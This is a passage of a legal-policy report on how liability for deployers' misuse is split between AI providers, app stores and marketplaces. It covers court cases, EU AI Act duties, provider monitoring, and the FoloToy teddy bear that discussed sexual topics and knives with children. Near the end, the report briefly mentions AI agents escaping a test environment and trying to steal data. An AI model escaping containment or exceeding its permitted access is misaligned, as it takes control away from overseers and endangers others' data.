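Apple also argues that the alleged duty depends on content. The players accept that Apple may process a subscription to the *New York Times*, so only an app's content could make a payment unlawful. To tell which payments are lawful, Apple would have to examine how developers use virtual goods in millions of apps and compare each use with the laws of 50 states. Apple contrasts this with a case where Santa Monica barred home-rental websites from taking bookings for unlicensed properties. Those websites could check each address against the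 city's list, but no government publishes a list of illegal game chips.

Edelson PC replies that gambling with virtual chips isn't publishing. The stores could keep every casino app and refuse only the purchases, by checking payment requests that the public never sees. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) is a campaign group that supports the players. Its *In re* argues that Congress wanted the statute to spare online services the "moderator's dilemma", in which a service must remove everything unlawful, remove nothing or stop hosting other people's content. A store that can comply without removing anything does not face that choice.

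Apple is right that someone has to know what a payment is for before refusing it. That is hardly a burden for the roughly 50 casino apps the players name, since Apple has already reviewed them. The burden would be much greater if the same reasoning covered every digital purchase that might break some state's law. The Ninth Circuit has not yet decided the appeal, and the trial court has paused the cases until it does.

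The bookshop comparison suits Apple better than it would suit an AI provider. A bookshop sells what somebody else wrote, and courts haven't settled whether a model's answers count as someone else's content.

### Nudify apps and the demands to remove Grok

App stores can miss abusive apps even when they review apps before listing them. In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, a group that investigates technology companies, reported finding 55 "nudify" apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's. These apps use AI to turn photographs of clothed people into naked or sexualised images. An analytics firm estimated that people had downloaded the apps 705 million times and spent $117 million in them.

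Both stores already had rules against this. After the report, Apple said it had removed 28 of the apps, and Google said it had suspended several. Some of the apps offered general image or video editing, so a reviewer who didn't try to undress someone in a test picture could have missed the problem. But the investigators found apps by searching the stores for words such as "nudify" and "undress", and the stores could have run the same searches.

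Lax checking by the two stores is a more likely explanation than their commission. A 30 percent commission on $117 million would have brought them about $35 million in total, a tiny part of what they earn from apps. A flat listing fee wouldn't have made them check more carefully.

In the same weeks, users of the social network X were getting Grok, the chatbot made by X's owner xAI, to undress women and children in photographs. On 9 January three US senators, Ron Wyden, Ed Markey and Ben Ray Luján, asked Apple and Google to remove both X and Grok from their stores until the problem was fixed. The senators wrote that inaction would undermine the companies' claim, made to the public and in court, that their stores were safer than downloading apps from elsewhere. They also pointed out that both companies had quickly removed apps that let people report where immigration officers were. Campaign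 groups repeated the demand the following week.

Neither store removed either app. X first limited image generation on its network to paying subscribers, then said it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothes. The first change strengthened Apple's financial link to the image tool, because Apple would now earn a commission when someone subscribed through an iPhone to use it. The women in the pictures had an equally strong case for having the apps removed when the tool was free.

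Removing X would also have taken a social network away from many people who had never made such an image. Like a card network, an app store can act only against the whole app, whereas xAI ran the model and could block just the edits.

### Shotgun shells and laptop batteries

Courts have imposed heavier liability on companies that help sell defective goods, and in California the company's income is part of the test. That test comes from *Kasel v. Remington Arms* (1972), in which an American was injured in Mexico when a shotgun shell exploded. A Mexican company had made the shell under Remington's trademark. Remington owned part of that company and gave it technical help. The court held that Remington could be strictly liable, meaning liable without proof of carelessness, although it had neither made nor sold the shell.

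As later courts state the test, an injured person has to show three things about a company that stands outside the usual chain of manufacturer, distributor and shop:

1. It received a direct financial benefit from its activities and from the sale of the product.
2. Its role was integral to the business, so that its conduct was a necessary factor in bringing the product to consumers.
3. It had control over the making or distribution of the product, or a substantial ability to influence it.

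A California appeal court applied this to Amazon in *Bolger v. Amazon* (2020). Angela Bolger had bought a replacement laptop battery for $12.30 from a Hong Kong company that traded on Amazon under another name. The battery exploded and burned her badly. Amazon had stored the battery in a warehouse, taken her payment and sent it in Amazon packaging. Its fees came to $4.87, about 40 percent of the price.

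The fee met the first requirement easily. For the others, the court relied on the fact that Amazon had brought Bolger to the listing, controlled her contact with the seller and set the terms on which the seller could trade. Amazon could also demand proof of safety or remove a product. The court thought that Amazon could press sellers to make their goods safer, and that an injured customer might be unable to hold the seller liable. It rejected Amazon's Section 230 defence because the claim concerned Amazon's part in the sale, not the words of the listing. In *Loomis v. Amazon* (2021), another California court let a similar claim proceed over a hoverboard that had never been in an Amazon warehouse.

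The Texas Supreme Court reached the opposite result in *Amazon v. McMillan* (2021). A small child swallowed the battery from a remote control that her family had bought through Amazon from another company. Amazon had again stored the product, taken the payment, shipped the package and kept a fee. But Texas defines a "seller" by statute, and the court read the definition to cover only those who gave up legal title to the product at some point on its way to the customer. The other company had kept title until the sale, so Amazon wasn't a seller.

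Amazon earned its money the same way in both cases, but it won in Texas and lost in California. The fee made no difference in Texas. In California it was necessary for liability, but the result depended mostly on the second and third requirements. A test based on the fee alone would also cover the company that processed Bolger's card payment.

A model provider would probably meet the first requirement through either a revenue share or a token fee, since both earn it money from the application's use. Its model is integral to Penpal, although Penpal could argue that it might have used another one. The provider also has more influence over how the model behaves than Amazon had over a battery factory. But *Kasel* applies to defective products, and the man's conduct isn't obviously a product defect. Whether a model counts as a product is a separate question of AI law.

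Strict liability isn't a duty to police, either. If a battery sold on a marketplace explodes, the marketplace owes the same damages whether or not it inspected the battery. Liability does give it a reason to inspect when inspections cost less than the injuries they prevent.

Some laws directly require platforms to check who uses them. Under the federal INFORM Consumers Act, in force since 2023, a marketplace must verify the identity, tax number and bank details of any seller who makes at least 200 sales of new goods in a year, totaling $5,000 or more. The threshold depends on the seller's sales, not on what the marketplace earns from them. A Texas law requires app stores to verify users' ages. Law360's *Tech Group Urges High Court To Block Texas App Store Law* reports that a federal appeals court let the state move forward with the law, and that a trade group asked the Supreme Court to intervene.

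### Europe's "active role"

The European Union's highest court has answered the question about payment more clearly than any American court. Under EU law, a company isn't liable for information it stores for its users as long as it doesn't know of anything illegal and acts quickly when it finds out. In *Google France* (2010), makers of luxury goods complained that sellers of imitations were buying Google advertisements that appeared when people searched for the genuine brands. Google charged for each click, so it earned more when more people clicked on advertisements for imitations.

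The court held that Google did not lose its protection merely because it was paid and set the terms of payment. Protection depended on whether Google's role was neutral, meaning technical, automatic and passive, without knowledge of the advertisements or control over them. Helping to write an advertisement or choose its keywords could count against Google.

*L'Oréal v. eBay* (2011) applied the same rule to a marketplace that charged sellers a percentage of each completed sale. L'Oréal had found counterfeit and unauthorised cosmetics on eBay. The court again held that being paid was not enough to remove the protection. But eBay would lose the protection if it had played an *active role*, by helping sellers improve the presentation of their offers or by promoting them. Even a passive marketplace loses its protection if it knows of facts that should have made a careful business realise that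 an offer was illegal.

eBay's position shows how the parts fit together. A counterfeit perfume that sold for €50 would have earned eBay a few euros under its ordinary terms, and that alone would not have cost it the protection. If eBay had bought advertisements on Google to promote the same listing, as L'Oréal said it did for some products, it could have lost the protection for that listing even if nobody bought the perfume and eBay earned nothing.

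Neither judgment required a marketplace to search everything it hosted. The Digital Services Act, which now contains the hosting rules, keeps the ban on general monitoring duties. But it requires marketplaces to identify their traders and make reasonable efforts to check at random whether official databases list the products on offer as illegal.

A December 2025 decision went further, in a case similar to the colleague's. Someone had posted an advertisement on Russmedia's Romanian marketplace that falsely said a woman was offering sexual services and included her photographs and telephone number. The site removed it within an hour of her complaint, but copies had already spread. The court held that data protection law made the marketplace partly responsible for the personal data in its advertisements. Before publishing an advertisement, the marketplace must identify whether it contains sensitive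 data and, if so, check that the advertiser is the person described or has that person's explicit consent. It couldn't use the hosting protection to avoid these duties.

Russmedia's terms gave it the right to use, copy and alter the advertisements for its own business purposes, and the court treated this as a sign that it was more than a passive host. But the duty applies whether or not the advertiser paid, and the woman didn't have to show that Russmedia earned anything from the advertisement about her.

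### What a provider has in common with a store

A provider that only sells API access accepts deployers on standard terms and may never look at their applications. If it also runs a store for applications built on its model, reviews them and decides which to recommend, it takes on the role of an app store. The argument that it should search its store for nudify apps would then rest on the same facts as the case against Apple and Google, whether or not it took a commission.

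The European test is harder for a provider to meet than for a store. eBay could say that its system automatically displayed what sellers had written, but a model composes its replies. As with the American safe harbour for hosts, a court could find that composing replies isn't storing a user's information, in which case the hosting protection wouldn't apply. If it did apply, *L'Oréal* suggests that the provider's 20 percent share wouldn't remove it, but that helping Penpal to promote characters based on real people might.

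## Can a model provider see and stop what deployers do?

An app store can only remove Penpal as a whole, but a provider that runs its own model processes every message before the character replies. How much the provider can see and stop depends on what it asks deployers at the start, what it checks and stores, and what it has promised not to look at.

### Vetting and rules

OpenAI used to review applications one by one. According to the changelog in its usage policies, it stopped making developers wait for approval in October 2022, and two weeks later it stopped requiring them to register their applications. It said it would look for violations with automated and manual checks instead.

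In March 2026 the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, tested what AI providers ask of developers who sign up. Landymore's *Children's Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them* reports that OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked for little more than an email address and a credit card number. Only Anthropic asked what the testers meant to build and whether it was for minors. PIRG then built a chatbot that simulated an AI teddy bear on three platforms, in less than 15 minutes each. *Many AI toys claim to use chatbots meant for adults and teens*, NBC News Clone's rewritten copy of an NBC News report, identifies the platforms as Google's, Anthropic's and OpenAI's. Anthropic's questions therefore didn't keep the testers out, though Anthropic allows products for minors if the developer adds suitable safeguards.

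Stricter vetting would catch some deployers whose whole product breaks the rules. It would do little about Penpal, which could truthfully describe itself as a companion app for adults. Vetting would not screen the man with the transcripts, who signs up later as one of 100,000 subscribers and never fills in the provider's form.

OpenAI still requires approval in a few cases. Government customers need it for national security work. OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) lists a new approval requirement for "model-access intermediaries", which are companies that let others use OpenAI's models directly. Penpal wouldn't need approval merely because its characters run on the model.

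For everyone else, the provider relies on its usage policy. OpenAI's current policy forbids non-consensual intimate content and the use of someone's likeness without consent in ways that could confuse people about what is authentic. Both rules fit the colleague's case well. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026) are stricter about children and bar any application aimed at people under 18 or likely to be used by them. PIRG nevertheless found at least five toys on sale that claimed to run on Google's Gemini models. A rule gives the provider a contractual right to act against a deployer, but someone still has to notice the breach.

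### Checking, investigating and banning

Providers detect misuse mostly with *classifiers*, AI models that sort text into categories such as harassment or sexual content. A classifier can check a request before the main model answers it, or the answer before the deployer receives it. Google's *Abuse monitoring* describes automated scans of API use for hate speech, harassment and other forbidden content, and staff reviews of projects that repeatedly look suspicious. OpenAI told PIRG that it also runs classifiers. Anthropic reserves the right to block or modify an answer when the request breaks its policy, according to a passage quoted by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms.

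People can't read everything a classifier flags. If Penpal's 100,000 subscribers each send 400 messages a month, the model answers 40 million messages. If the classifier wrongly flags one harmless message in a thousand, it produces about 40,000 false alarms a month. At two minutes each, checking the false alarms from this one app would occupy more than eight full-time reviewers.

Looking for repeated flags helps a great deal. If errors were random, only about six of the 98,000 harmless subscribers would get five or more false flags in a month. But errors aren't random, and someone writing a horror story with a character will set off the classifier repeatedly. A provider also can't wait for a pattern when a single message suggests that a child is in danger, so it has to treat the most serious categories differently.

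Once staff confirm a problem, they have to decide whom to act against. Google Cloud's employees may read the flagged requests and ask the customer, which here would be Penpal, to explain. They may suspend a customer that fails to deal with the behaviour. If Penpal labels each request with an identifier for the subscriber who sent it, as OpenAI encourages developers to do, the provider can tell Penpal which account to close. Otherwise the provider can't tell Penpal's subscribers apart and has to ask Penpal to find the man.

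Anthropic banned 690,000 accounts in the first half of 2025, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2025), 1.45 million in the second half, according to the January 2026 edition, and 11.4 million in the first half of 2026, according to the July edition. In that last period, users appealed 398,000 times and Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans, a little over a tenth of the number of appeals. The great majority of banned users never appealed, so these figures don't measure how often Anthropic bans people by mistake.

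The totals are also hard to read as evidence that Anthropic polices deployers. Anthropic doesn't separate businesses that use its API from people who use its own chatbot. It counts accounts, so banning an app with 100,000 subscribers could add no more to the total than banning one student. Anthropic also bans accounts for reasons that needn't involve harm, such as signing up from a country it doesn't serve. The eightfold increase in half a year could reflect more misuse, more users, better detection or some mixture.

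Its child-safety figures are more specific. In the first half of 2026 Anthropic sent 15,079 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearing house for reports of child sexual abuse material. Of these, 12,614 came from comparing files with digital fingerprints of known abuse images, and 2,018 from a classifier that looks for new ones. Fingerprint matching works because these images are illegal whoever uploads them and whatever app they use, but it can't identify harassment, which depends on context.

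### What the provider can't see

Investigators need stored conversations, but some deployers arrange for the provider not to keep any. Under *zero data retention*, the provider discards requests and answers once it has processed them. A classifier can still check each message as it arrives, but nobody can review the messages later. If the colleague writes in with her name and a copy of the transcripts, a provider with logs can search for the original conversations, while a provider without logs can only monitor new ones.

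Google Cloud lets customers ask to opt out of its abuse logging. An earlier version of the policy exempted every customer with an invoiced billing account. Billing therefore affected how much Google recorded, but the exemption depended on invoicing, not on whether Google charged a percentage of revenue.

Deployers have good reasons for wanting this. A law firm's requests contain its clients' secrets, and a drug company's may describe a compound it hasn't patented. Google Cloud warns that its abuse logs aren't covered by the encryption keys that customers manage themselves, and such a customer may be unable to accept that. Penpal's harmless subscribers have an interest in privacy too, because many of them tell their characters things they have told nobody else. Each of their conversations that a reviewer opens to look for the man is a small intrusion.

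A provider sees less of what deployers do if another company resells its model. When Penpal buys Anthropic's model through Amazon Bedrock, Amazon runs the service and the messages go to Amazon's computers. Anthropic's usage policy may still apply, but Anthropic has to rely on Amazon to notice a breach or pass on a complaint. Anthropic describes its detection of child abuse images only for "first-party" services.

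Even a provider that stores and reads everything may not recognise the wrong. The man's messages give a character a name, a job and some turns of phrase, which is what every Penpal subscriber does. They don't show that the woman exists or that she never agreed, and he posts the transcripts on a different website. The colleague is the first person who could recognise what happened. According to Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026), the company combines its own detection with reports from users for parts of its consumer chatbot. The colleague isn't a user, so a provider that relies on reports has to accept them from non-users too.

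### FoloToy's teddy bear

Kumma was a $99 teddy bear with a chatbot, made by the Singapore company FoloToy. It used OpenAI's GPT-4o by default, but buyers could choose other models. On 13 November 2025, PIRG published its tests of the bear and two other toys for children aged 3 to 12. When the researchers brought up a sexual topic, Kumma explained it in detail and introduced others. Its answers became more graphic during conversations of up to an hour, according to AFP's *Singapore AI teddy back on sale after recall over sex chat scare*. The bear also told the researchers where to find knives, pills and matches.

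OpenAI confirmed the next day that it had suspended FoloToy for breaking its policies (Landymore, *OpenAI Blocks Toymaker After Its AI Teddy Bear Is Caught*), though Veltman (2025), in *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn*, puts the suspension a few days later. FoloToy had at first promised to withdraw only Kumma, but it stopped selling all its toys and announced a safety audit.

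OpenAI responded quickly, and much faster than Visa did to Perfect 10, but it was reacting to what PIRG had found. It told Veltman that its rules apply to every developer who uses its API and that it monitors and enforces them, yet neither Veltman nor Landymore reports that its monitoring had caught the bear before PIRG did. Part of the difficulty may have been context, because a question about how to light a match is ordinary when an adult asks a chatbot and alarming only when a four-year-old asks a teddy bear. OpenAI could have learned that FoloToy made toys by asking when the company signed up or by looking at its website.

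FoloToy was selling Kumma again before the end of the month, after what it called a full week of review. Nobody outside the company could tell which model the bear now used. AFP found that FoloToy's website named Coze, a platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. Landymore's *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives* reported that the bear's web portal offered two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.1, while Gizmodo reported that the website still advertised GPT-4o. In March 2026 FoloToy was still claiming to offer GPT-5.1, but OpenAI told PIRG that FoloToy remained cut off. Toymakers' claims about which model they use are weak evidence, since the makers of some toys in PIRG's survey misspelled the names of OpenAI's products.

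The suspension also applied only to OpenAI's models. Some of the bear's answers about knives and matches came from a model made by Mistral, a French company. Buyers could select that model instead of OpenAI's, and OpenAI had no way to switch it off.

A year later PIRG tested seven toys, and Kumma did better. Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026) reports that the bear cut off inappropriate conversations, even long ones, while a plastic bunny made by Alilo gave sexually explicit answers for the second year in a row. OpenAI's suspension may have contributed to Kumma's improvement, but so may bad publicity, newer models, and pressure from Congress. According to Fairplay, a children's advocacy group, two US senators wrote to FoloToy and five other toy companies about their safeguards.

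Shops may be better placed than model providers to police chatbot toys. Amazon can see from a listing that a product is a plush rabbit for ages three and up, while a provider that asks no questions at sign-up may see only text. In November 2026 more than 155 child-safety groups and experts asked Amazon and eBay to stop selling chatbot toys. Ulanoff (2026) reports in *Amazon is pulling many AI toys from its store* that ten days later Amazon was withdrawing many of them and introducing stricter checks.

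In an earlier case, OpenAI suspended the account of Delphi in January 2024. The start-up had built a talking imitation of Dean Phillips, then a candidate for US president, for a group that supported him. Spectrum News (2024) reports that the bot carried a disclaimer and that one of the group's founders had been chief of staff to OpenAI's chief executive. OpenAI cited its rules against political campaigning and impersonation. Like Kumma, the bot was a public product that anyone could try, but nobody outside Penpal can try the character that the man has made.

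### When anyone can run a copy

All these powers depend on the provider running the model. A model's *weights* are the numbers, set in training, that determine how it answers. Some developers, including Meta with Llama, let others download the weights. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model without sending anything to its developer.

| Where the model runs | Who receives the messages | Who can refuse a request |
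|---|---|---|
| The developer's computers | The developer and Penpal | The developer or Penpal |
| A separate host's computers | The host and Penpal | The host or Penpal |
| Penpal's own computers | Penpal | Penpal |

Meta's agreements to share hosts' revenue belong in the middle row, where a developer can earn money from every conversation without seeing any of them. The developer can still choose its hosts and require them by contract to monitor use, though it relies on them to do the checking. Such contracts may be easier to enforce than a licence that anyone can accept by downloading a file.

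If Penpal moves Llama onto its own machines, Meta stops receiving payments from the host, and the host can no longer intervene. Meta could still sue Penpal for breaking the licence, if it found out, but a court order takes months, while an API provider can close an account in minutes. The developer's best opportunity to intervene is before release, when it can train the model to refuse some requests and decide whether to publish the weights at all. No developer could meet a duty to monitor private copies, however much it earned from them.

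### What a revenue share adds

A provider needs regular sales reports to collect 20 percent of Penpal's revenue. The contract may also include an *audit right*, which lets the provider or its accountant inspect the deployer's books.

The sales reports can show a provider what a deployer is selling. Suppose that Penpal takes in $1 million a month from 97,000 subscribers who pay $10 and 600 who pay $50 for a plan called "Real People". The provider would see that plan on the second line of the report, with sales of $30,000, of which the provider gets $6,000, and would learn that Penpal charges extra for imitating real people. It would find it hard to claim later that it hadn't known. An auditor might also find refunds, or a lawyer's invoices for answering complaints from the people imitated. A provider that charges by the token doesn't routinely receive any of these documents.

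But if the man is on the $10 plan, his payment is one of 97,000 identical ones. Sales reports are nearly useless for finding misuse scattered among ordinary customers. They are useful against a deployer that sells misuse as a product, but even a provider that charges by the token could learn about the "Real People" plan for free by reading Penpal's price list.

Royalty audits also typically happen after an accounting period ends and cover financial records, so an accountant might arrive a year after the transcripts went online and have no right to ask about them. A provider could negotiate a broader right to inspect how many complaints Penpal receives and how quickly it deals with them. That would help much more, but it doesn't require a revenue share. OpenAI already considers a partner's safeguards and commitments when deciding whether to grant an exception to its usage policies.

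Sales reports are most useful to a developer when it can't see the conversations because of zero data retention, resale through a cloud company or downloaded weights. A strange pattern in the revenue may then be its only warning. The developer can also do least by itself in these cases, and will probably have to ask the host or Penpal to investigate.

Joint product work gives a provider better information than accounts do. OpenAI partnered with the toymaker Mattel in 2025 and said the first products would be for families and older customers, not children under 13. A company that helps design a product knows who it is for before anyone uses it, whereas OpenAI cut off FoloToy only after PIRG had tested Kumma. This knowledge comes from working together, whatever form payment takes, and courts may treat the same closeness as evidence of control. Landymore wondered whether OpenAI would cut off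 Mattel as readily as it had FoloToy.

A provider that runs a marketplace also gains power over its sellers, whether or not it takes a commission. OpenAI's *Commerce policies* (2026) cover merchants, product listings and the web pages they link to, and let OpenAI remove a seller for any reason. An API contract alone wouldn't normally lead a provider to examine a deployer's web pages.

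## How do AI laws and lawsuits divide responsibility between provider and deployer?

OpenAI built the model that FoloToy put in its toy bear for small children. AI laws have to settle what each company in such a pair is responsible for. Lawmakers and judges have based a provider's duties on what its model can do, how much control it keeps, what it knows, who last modified the product, and how it earns its money. The last of these matters least. A few rules depend on whether a company charges at all, or on its total revenue, but none of the main European and American rules gives a provider heavier duties because it takes a percentage of a deployer's revenue.

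Similarly, Reed and colleagues would divide responsibility according to what each company contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented, regardless of how it earned its money.

### The EU's rules for models

The EU's AI Act distinguishes a model from a system built with it. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), the company that develops the model behind Penpal is the model's provider, and Penpal may be the system's provider.

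A *general-purpose* model is one that can do many different tasks. Its provider must write technical documentation, give companies like Penpal the information they need to build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The documentation must include the provider's usage policy, but at this level the provider doesn't have to look for people who break it.

The Act places heavier duties on providers of more capable models. It presumes that a model poses *systemic risk*, meaning a risk of harm on a very large scale, if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The provider of such a model must test it, reduce the large-scale risks, protect it from theft, and track and report serious incidents. The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that releasing the model as open source doesn't remove these duties.

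One man's transcripts are not a systemic risk. But under the guidelines, an event can be a serious incident even if the model led to it only indirectly, and the Act's list of such events includes serious harm to a person's health. If the colleague became gravely ill because of the transcripts, the provider might have to report it, whether or not Penpal paid the provider anything.

Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers for breaking these rules. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A provider with annual revenue of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, whether it earned the money from revenue shares or token fees.

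### Charging for an open model

A developer loses one exemption if it monetises its model. The exemption applies to developers that release a model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights, architecture and information on how to use it. They don't have to write the technical documentation or prepare information for downstream companies, and those based outside the EU don't need a representative there. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk.

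In its guidelines, the European Commission interprets monetisation broadly to include charging a price, advertising on the only website that hosts the model, and most collection of personal data in return for access. The table applies the guidelines to a small developer that publishes its model's weights.

| How the developer earns money | Does it keep the exemption? |
|---|---|
| 5 percent of each deployer's revenue | No |
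| A flat €50 a month from each deployer | No |
| Nothing from universities, a fee from businesses | No |
| Optional paid support for a model that is free to use | Yes |
| Payments from one microenterprise to another | Yes |

The percentage and the flat fee have the same effect because, under the guidelines, the exemption for open models depends only on whether people must pay. A developer that starts charging has to document its model, but it doesn't have to look for harassers. The Commission defends the exemption because open models help research and are already transparent. Neither reason concerns whether developers profit from wrongdoing.

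Penpal's provider would never have had the exemption if it sold access through an API and kept its weights private. Meta does publish Llama's weights, but its licence has required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for separate permission. Under the guidelines, a user threshold of this kind disqualifies a licence. Llama would therefore fall outside the exemption even if its hosts paid Meta nothing.

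### Changing a model or its purpose

A deployer can take on a provider's duties by changing the model. The guidelines suggest that this happens when the change uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the original took 90 million hours of processor time, Penpal would need more than 30 million hours on the same processors. A company that only teaches a model to chat in character would use far less. Even above the threshold, Penpal would have to document only its own changes, unless the original model posed systemic risk.

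Changing a system's purpose can matter more. Suppose a company sells a general-purpose assistant, and Penpal turns it into a tool that interviews and scores job applicants. The Act classes recruitment as a *high-risk* use, so Penpal would become the provider of the high-risk system and have to meet the Act's safety requirements for it.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) revised this rule in July 2026. Under the revision, the original company stops being the provider of that system but must help the new provider by handing over documentation, explaining known limitations and failures, and giving technical access for testing. It can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A company that supplies a model for a high-risk system must also agree in writing with the system's provider on what information and help it will give.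 The regulation also postponed the duties for many high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

These rules require the original company to share what it knows with the company that changed the product, but not to monitor what that company's customers do.

### The ban on intimate deepfakes

Another change made in July comes closer to a duty to police use. The EU banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images, video, audio "or similar material" of an identifiable person without that person's consent. A company may not put a system on the market if it intends the system to produce this material, or if the material is a foreseeable and reproducible result and the company has no reasonable safeguards against it.

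The safeguards must correct misuse that the company observes or others report. The regulation's preamble lists filters, abuse detection and a way for people to complain. It adds that companies with effective control over a system, for instance because people use it through the company's website, could also track and report misuse. The test therefore combines foreseeability with control, and it applies to free and paid nudify apps alike.

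Transcripts alone probably fall outside the ban, because the preamble explains "realistic" in terms of a person's face, voice or body. But if Penpal's characters could speak, and the man gave his character the colleague's voice for a sexual conversation, the ban could apply to Penpal, which sells the system. A company that supplies only the model could argue that the ban covers systems, not models. The ban might not apply to the man either, because the Act doesn't count people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes as deployers. Other laws, including criminal law, could still apply to him.

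### Software as a product in Europe

Regulators enforce the AI Act, whereas the EU's revised Product Liability Directive lets injured people claim compensation. The directive applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. It counts software as a product, even when people use it over the internet, and makes manufacturers strictly liable for defects.

A person injured by a defect in Penpal could claim against Penpal as the manufacturer. If the defect came from the model, she could also claim against the provider as the maker of a component. Each would owe her the full amount, though she could collect it only once. The provider would have a defence if the defect came from Penpal's design or from instructions Penpal gave it. For example, the provider could raise this defence if Penpal told the model to insult users who tried to cancel. The defence would be harder to establish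 if the model insulted people despite Penpal's instructions to be kind.

The Directive would cover psychological harm to the colleague if it was medically recognised, but not humiliation or a damaged reputation alone. She would also need to show that the product was defective. *Law at the Speed of AI* notes that a court must consider how people could reasonably be expected to use the product, as well as its ability to keep learning after sale. The Directive's preamble gives the inattention of machine operators and the behaviour of children as examples of misuse to expect, and deliberate harassment may not fit. If she proved that a defect helped to cause her illness, the man's part in it wouldn't reduce what the companies owed her.

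Payment matters here much as it does for open models. The Directive excludes free and open-source software that its maker develops or supplies outside a commercial activity. Suppose a student gives away a small model and Penpal builds it into the app. If the model is defective, an injured subscriber can claim against Penpal but not the student. If the student sold the model as a business, the exclusion would not apply, whether Penpal paid 5 percent of its revenue or €50 a month. Supplying software in exchange for personal data usually counts as commercial too.

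### Google and Character.AI

The best-known American suit against an upstream AI company is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with characters on Character.AI, a companion app much like Penpal. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that runs the app, its two founders and Google.

The founders had developed chatbots at Google before leaving to start Character Technologies. Garcia alleged that the app's model grew out of their work there, and that Google later supplied the cloud computing the app depended on. In August 2024, six months after her son's death, Google hired the founders back and licensed the company's technology in a deal that press reports valued at $2.7 billion. The money mostly went from Google to the app's developer, the opposite direction from a revenue share.

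Garcia had two main theories for holding Google liable. The first was that Google made a component of the product. A component maker can be liable for a defective product if it took a substantial part in building the component into the product and this made the product defective. The second was that Google had aided and abetted Character Technologies.

In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let both theories against Google go forward. She treated the app as a product to the extent that Garcia's claims concerned its design rather than the ideas its characters expressed. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* cites the case as a sign that courts are starting to apply product liability to AI. On the component theory, Conway relied on the allegation that Google had helped integrate its models into the app. On aiding and abetting, she found it plausible that Google's cloud services were a substantial help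 and that Google knew of the dangers, partly because of warnings raised inside Google while the founders worked there.

Neither theory required Garcia to show that Google took a share of the app's subscription revenue. Both depended on Google having an unusually close relationship with the app's developer, as in the case against Salesforce, so the ruling poses less risk to a provider that sells Penpal the same API access it sells everyone else.

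The ruling also came before Garcia had to prove her allegations, so it decided less than the publicity suggested. In January 2026 Google, Character Technologies and the founders agreed to settle with Garcia and with families in several other states who had brought similar suits. They didn't publish the terms. No jury decided whether Google's part in the app made it liable.

### Other suits against upstream companies

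A suit filed in December 2025 comes closer to the question of revenue sharing. The estate of Suzanne Adams, a Connecticut woman whose son killed her, sued OpenAI and Microsoft, alleging that ChatGPT had reinforced his delusions about her. Microsoft has invested in OpenAI and, according to press reports, received 20 percent of its revenue. But the complaint accuses Microsoft of approving the release of a version of ChatGPT despite knowing that OpenAI had cut the safety tests short. If that is true, Microsoft knew of the danger and had some power over the release, and it would have had both without the revenue share.

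Control can also make a supplier answerable for its customers' decisions. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a man rejected by many employers sued Workday, which had sold them software for screening applicants. *Law at the Speed of AI* notes that in July 2024 a federal court let him proceed with his claim that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. The employers had allegedly handed over part of the hiring decision to Workday, and most suppliers are not given that much control. The same paper cites a Canadian case that went against a deployer, Air Canada. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements.

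Google faced a different test in *Ambriz v. Google*, brought by people who had phoned companies such as Verizon. Google had used AI to listen to the calls and help the companies' staff. California law restricts outsiders from listening to a call without the callers' consent, and Google argued that it was only a tool of those companies. In February 2025 the judge let the claim proceed because Google was allegedly capable of using the calls to improve its own models. The callers didn't have to show that it had done so. Google's potential use of the data, rather than Verizon's payments, might have made it an outsider.

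California's suit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November 2026, concerns only the provider's own conduct. The state alleges that OpenAI tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards or monitoring and misled the public about safety. In one of the incidents behind the suit, in July, about 1,200 OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and tried to steal data, according to *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026). No deployer was involved, but if the court explains what monitoring a careful provider must do, lawyers will surely use that standard against providers whose deployers cause harm.

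Much of this litigation will depend on what companies foresaw. VandeHei and Allen (2026) point out in *Behind the Curtain* that AI companies have documented their products' risks in great detail, and that their lawyers may now want them to say less. A usage policy that forbids impersonation also helps show that the provider expected some people to try it. Providers can respond that they warned the public and worked to reduce the danger, which is a good defense if they also enforced the policy.

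### What Congress has proposed

Members of Congress have proposed several ways to divide liability, but none had become law by early October 2026. The most detailed is the AI LEAD Act, which senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's section-by-section summary, *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, the bill would make a developer liable for a defective design, a failure to warn, a broken promise about the product, or an unreasonably dangerous defect. A deployer would have the same liability if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it.

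The bill would also make Penpal pay in the developer's place if a defect in the model injured a subscriber and the developer was bankrupt or beyond the reach of American courts. Penpal could then try to recover the money from the developer. If the developer were solvent and in court, Penpal could leave the case, provided Penpal hadn't modified or misused the system. This would give deployers a reason to choose providers that can pay their debts, which might favour the largest ones.

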